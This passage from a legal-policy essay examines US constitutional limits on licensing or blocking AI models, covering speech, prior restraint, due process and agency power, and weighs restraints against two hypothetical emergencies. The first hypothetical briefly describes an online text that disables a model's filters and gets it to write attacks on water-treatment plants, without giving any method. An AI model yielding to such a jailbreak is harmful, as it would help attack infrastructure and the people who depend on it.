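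The precedents on software are mixed. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal judge ruled that its source code, the version programmers write and read, was speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but did not extend the ruling to object code, the version a machine runs. The court later withdrew the panel's opinion, so it is not binding. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

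Model weights look more like object code than source code. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that weights work mainly as instructions for a machine, whereas people use source code to express ideas to one another. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that a safety law would restrict weights because of the dangerous things they enable, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code.

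Another essay on Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argues the opposite. It says that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech" themselves, so restrictions on them should face strict scrutiny. This argument is partly persuasive. People don't read a model's weights, but they use the model to learn about medicine, law and politics, so banning it is a little like closing a library. Developers also choose how a model should discuss these subjects, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as expression.

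Model outputs raise a separate problem because the First Amendment normally protects a speaker, and a model may not count as one. The law professor Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not themselves protected speech, but should get the weaker protection that courts give to listening and to tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

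A narrow blocking law would probably survive under most of these views. Officials who block a model because it can break into computers are acting on what it does. A ban based on the model's explanation of how to make a pathogen is harder to defend, since the danger lies in the information. But in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, even though the advice was speech. A law against "misinformation" or "manipulation" by AI would be much more vulnerable. These are predictions, and in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) presents his own study with Scher as a starting point.

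### Prior restraint and the safeguards of *Freedman v. Maryland*

A prior restraint is a government ban on expression before it is published. American courts distrust such bans more than punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the censor removed and so can't judge whether the censor was right. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government claimed that publication would harm national security.

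Courts treat licensing schemes somewhat more leniently. Mark and Scher expect them to treat the approval of AI models as an "administrative" prior restraint, which can be lawful if it has clear standards and proper procedures. The leading case on procedure is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. Under Maryland's law, a cinema owner had to go to court to challenge a ban, and the film stayed banned in the meantime. In one earlier case, the first ruling took four months and the final victory took six.

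The Supreme Court overturned Freedman's conviction and required three safeguards:

1. Officials may hold back a work only for a short, fixed period before a judge rules.
2. The judge must rule promptly.
3. Officials have to go to court themselves, and must prove there that the law allows them to ban the work.

In a 1971 case about imported photographs, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to go to court and the judge 60 days to decide.

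Later cases relaxed these requirements for licences that don't depend on what someone wants to say. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002) the Court held that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* procedures, as long as it had clear standards and applicants could go to court. A government lawyer would compare AI licensing to these park permits, because the tests measure what a model can do. A developer's lawyer could reply that a tester who reads a model's answers and marks some unacceptable acts much like a film censor.

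If *Freedman* applies, pre-approval without a deadline would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders would also be vulnerable to challenge, because they can last 45 days before a developer gets ordinary court review. A law that requires officials to go to a judge first would satisfy *Freedman* most easily. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. That seems wise, because the safeguards would slow the government somewhat and add legal work, but without them a court might strike down the whole scheme in the middle of an emergency.

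### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. This usually means officials must give a company notice, reasons and a chance to reply before they act. To decide how much process is due, judges weigh the company's interest, the risk of a mistake, how much that risk would fall with better procedures, and the government's need to act quickly.

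In an emergency, the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards. In 1908 the Supreme Court allowed Chicago to seize and destroy chicken that inspectors thought was rotten, because the owner could sue later. The same reasoning would probably let officials suspend a model for a few days on good evidence of an imminent attack. The analogy is weaker for a long suspension, since inspectors can usually recognise rotten chicken, while experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous.

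The two Anthropic rulings show how much depends on whether a judge believes there is an emergency. Judge Lin found no urgency that justified skipping a hearing before the designation. The D.C. Circuit found such urgency because a war with Iran began within days of the dispute, although the Pentagon kept using Claude during the war.

Mark and Scher consider due process a minor obstacle for approval rules, but advise Congress to specify when a developer becomes entitled to train or release a model. Recalls will generally need fuller procedures than refusals, because a company whose approved model already has customers has a stronger claim to keep selling it than a company that never received permission has to start.

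### How clearly Congress must grant the power

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing scheme for AI needs a new statute. The government could argue that judges tend to read national-security laws generously, as the D.C. Circuit did with the word "manipulate". A court might accept that argument and uphold a wartime order against one company, but the argument would be much weaker as support for a permanent system covering every developer.

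The statute must also guide the officials who use it. Courts usually accept a fairly vague principle from Congress, but when officials license speech, the Supreme Court requires standards that are "narrow, objective, and definite". A law requiring an agency to block models posing "unacceptable risk" would clearly grant a power, but it might fail this test if courts treated models as speech.

### Two emergencies

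The restraints that legislators could choose are easiest to judge by imagining what would happen under each of them.

In the first emergency, the threat is real. At 9 a.m. on a Tuesday, government testers find that a short text posted online overnight switches off a public model's filters and gets it to write working attacks on water-treatment plants. The developer thinks the testers are wrong and refuses to withdraw the model. Criminals will use the model in an attack at 6 p.m.

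In the second case, the accusation is false. The chief executive of another developer has criticised the president. An official claims, citing secret intelligence, that this developer's model helps people make biological weapons. The model gives no more help than two rival models, which the official leaves alone. The company earns $3 million a day from the model.

| Restraint | Real threat | False accusation |
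|---|---|---|
| A judge's order first | Hurts, unless a judge can rule that afternoon | Helps most, because the company loses nothing until the government has persuaded a judge |
| An emergency order that lapses after 72 hours | Helps, since officials can have the model offline by noon | Limits the loss to about $9 million, if officials can't repeat the order |
| Action only on listed violations | Hurts if the list requires an outside evaluator's report | Helps, because suspicion is not on the list |
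| Published reasons | Immediate publication would spread the text | Helps, unless officials keep everything secret |
| Deadlines for decisions | Little effect on the first day | Helps if the model returns when time runs out |
| Equal treatment of similar models | Hurts if officials must test rival models first | Helps, because the two rivals show that the danger is not special |
| A narrow list of risks | No cost, since cyberattacks are on the list | Little help, since biological weapons are on it too |
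| Independent appointment | Hurts if several commissioners must meet and vote | Helps if the president can't dismiss them |
| Expiry dates for long orders and for the law | A ban could lapse before the developer has a fix | Makes officials justify the ban again, and lets Congress end an abused power |

**A judge's order** could come in time for the real threat if the government kept a judge with a security clearance on call and its lawyers had a draft ready. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, normally for no more than 14 days. But a judge who hears only one side is a weak check. The secret American court that approves surveillance for intelligence purposes granted more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012 and rejected 11. Those figures exaggerate the court's leniency, because officials often revised weak applications before a final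 decision. Even so, the falsely accused company would much prefer a hearing where its own experts could speak.

A short emergency order followed by a hearing of this kind handles both cases fairly well. It prevents the attack and gets the innocent company before a judge by Friday. But without a rule against repetition, ten orders in a row would keep the model offline for 30 days and cost $90 million, so Congress should forbid a second order based on the same facts. At the hearing, the government should have to prove its case. If the judge asked only whether the official had acted reasonably, secret intelligence about a biological weapon might well be enough to uphold the order, given how the D.C. Circuit treated the Pentagon's fears.

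A list of violations needs one entry for emergencies, such as a dangerous result that the government's own testers have reproduced. In the first case, the testers could reproduce the result in an hour. The official in the second case would have to persuade them to falsify a result, or make the model look more dangerous than it was.

The government can give its reasons for blocking a model to different people at different times. The company should get them in full at once, under an obligation of secrecy, and lawyers with security clearances can examine intelligence that the company's managers may not see. The public could get a version a month later, without the details that would help an attacker. This adds little delay, though it does require officials to write down their evidence while they are busy.

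Deadlines protect an accused company only if the model goes back on sale when they expire. A small agency might then run out of time to investigate a real but complicated threat. Allowing one extension, with a judge's permission, would reduce that risk without letting officials delay indefinitely.

**Equal treatment** is best examined at the hearing. Officials should be able to block a model before they have tested every competitor, but they should then have to explain why they left similar models alone. They might respond by blocking those models too. That would be the right result if the danger is real, and if it isn't, more companies would have a reason to challenge the decision.

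Limiting the grounds for blocking a model to a narrow list of risks protects better against political control of what models say than against a false accusation that a model poses a listed risk. The list may also omit a new kind of danger. Congress could let the authority add a risk for six months while Congress considers a permanent change.

**Independent appointment** is hard to secure in the United States. In *Seila Law* (2020) the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president. In May 2025 the Court let President Trump keep members of two other agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. A commission might be less independent than its founding law provides. Federal judges serve for life and the president can't dismiss them, which is a strong reason to have a court make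 the decision after the first 72 hours.

**Expiry dates** matter most after the first week. If an order ends after 90 days unless officials produce new findings, a ban can't stay in force just because nobody reviews it, and an agency facing a lasting danger can renew the order with modest effort. An expiry date for the whole law is riskier. It lets Congress withdraw a power that officials have abused, but a small group of legislators could also block the renewal of a useful one.
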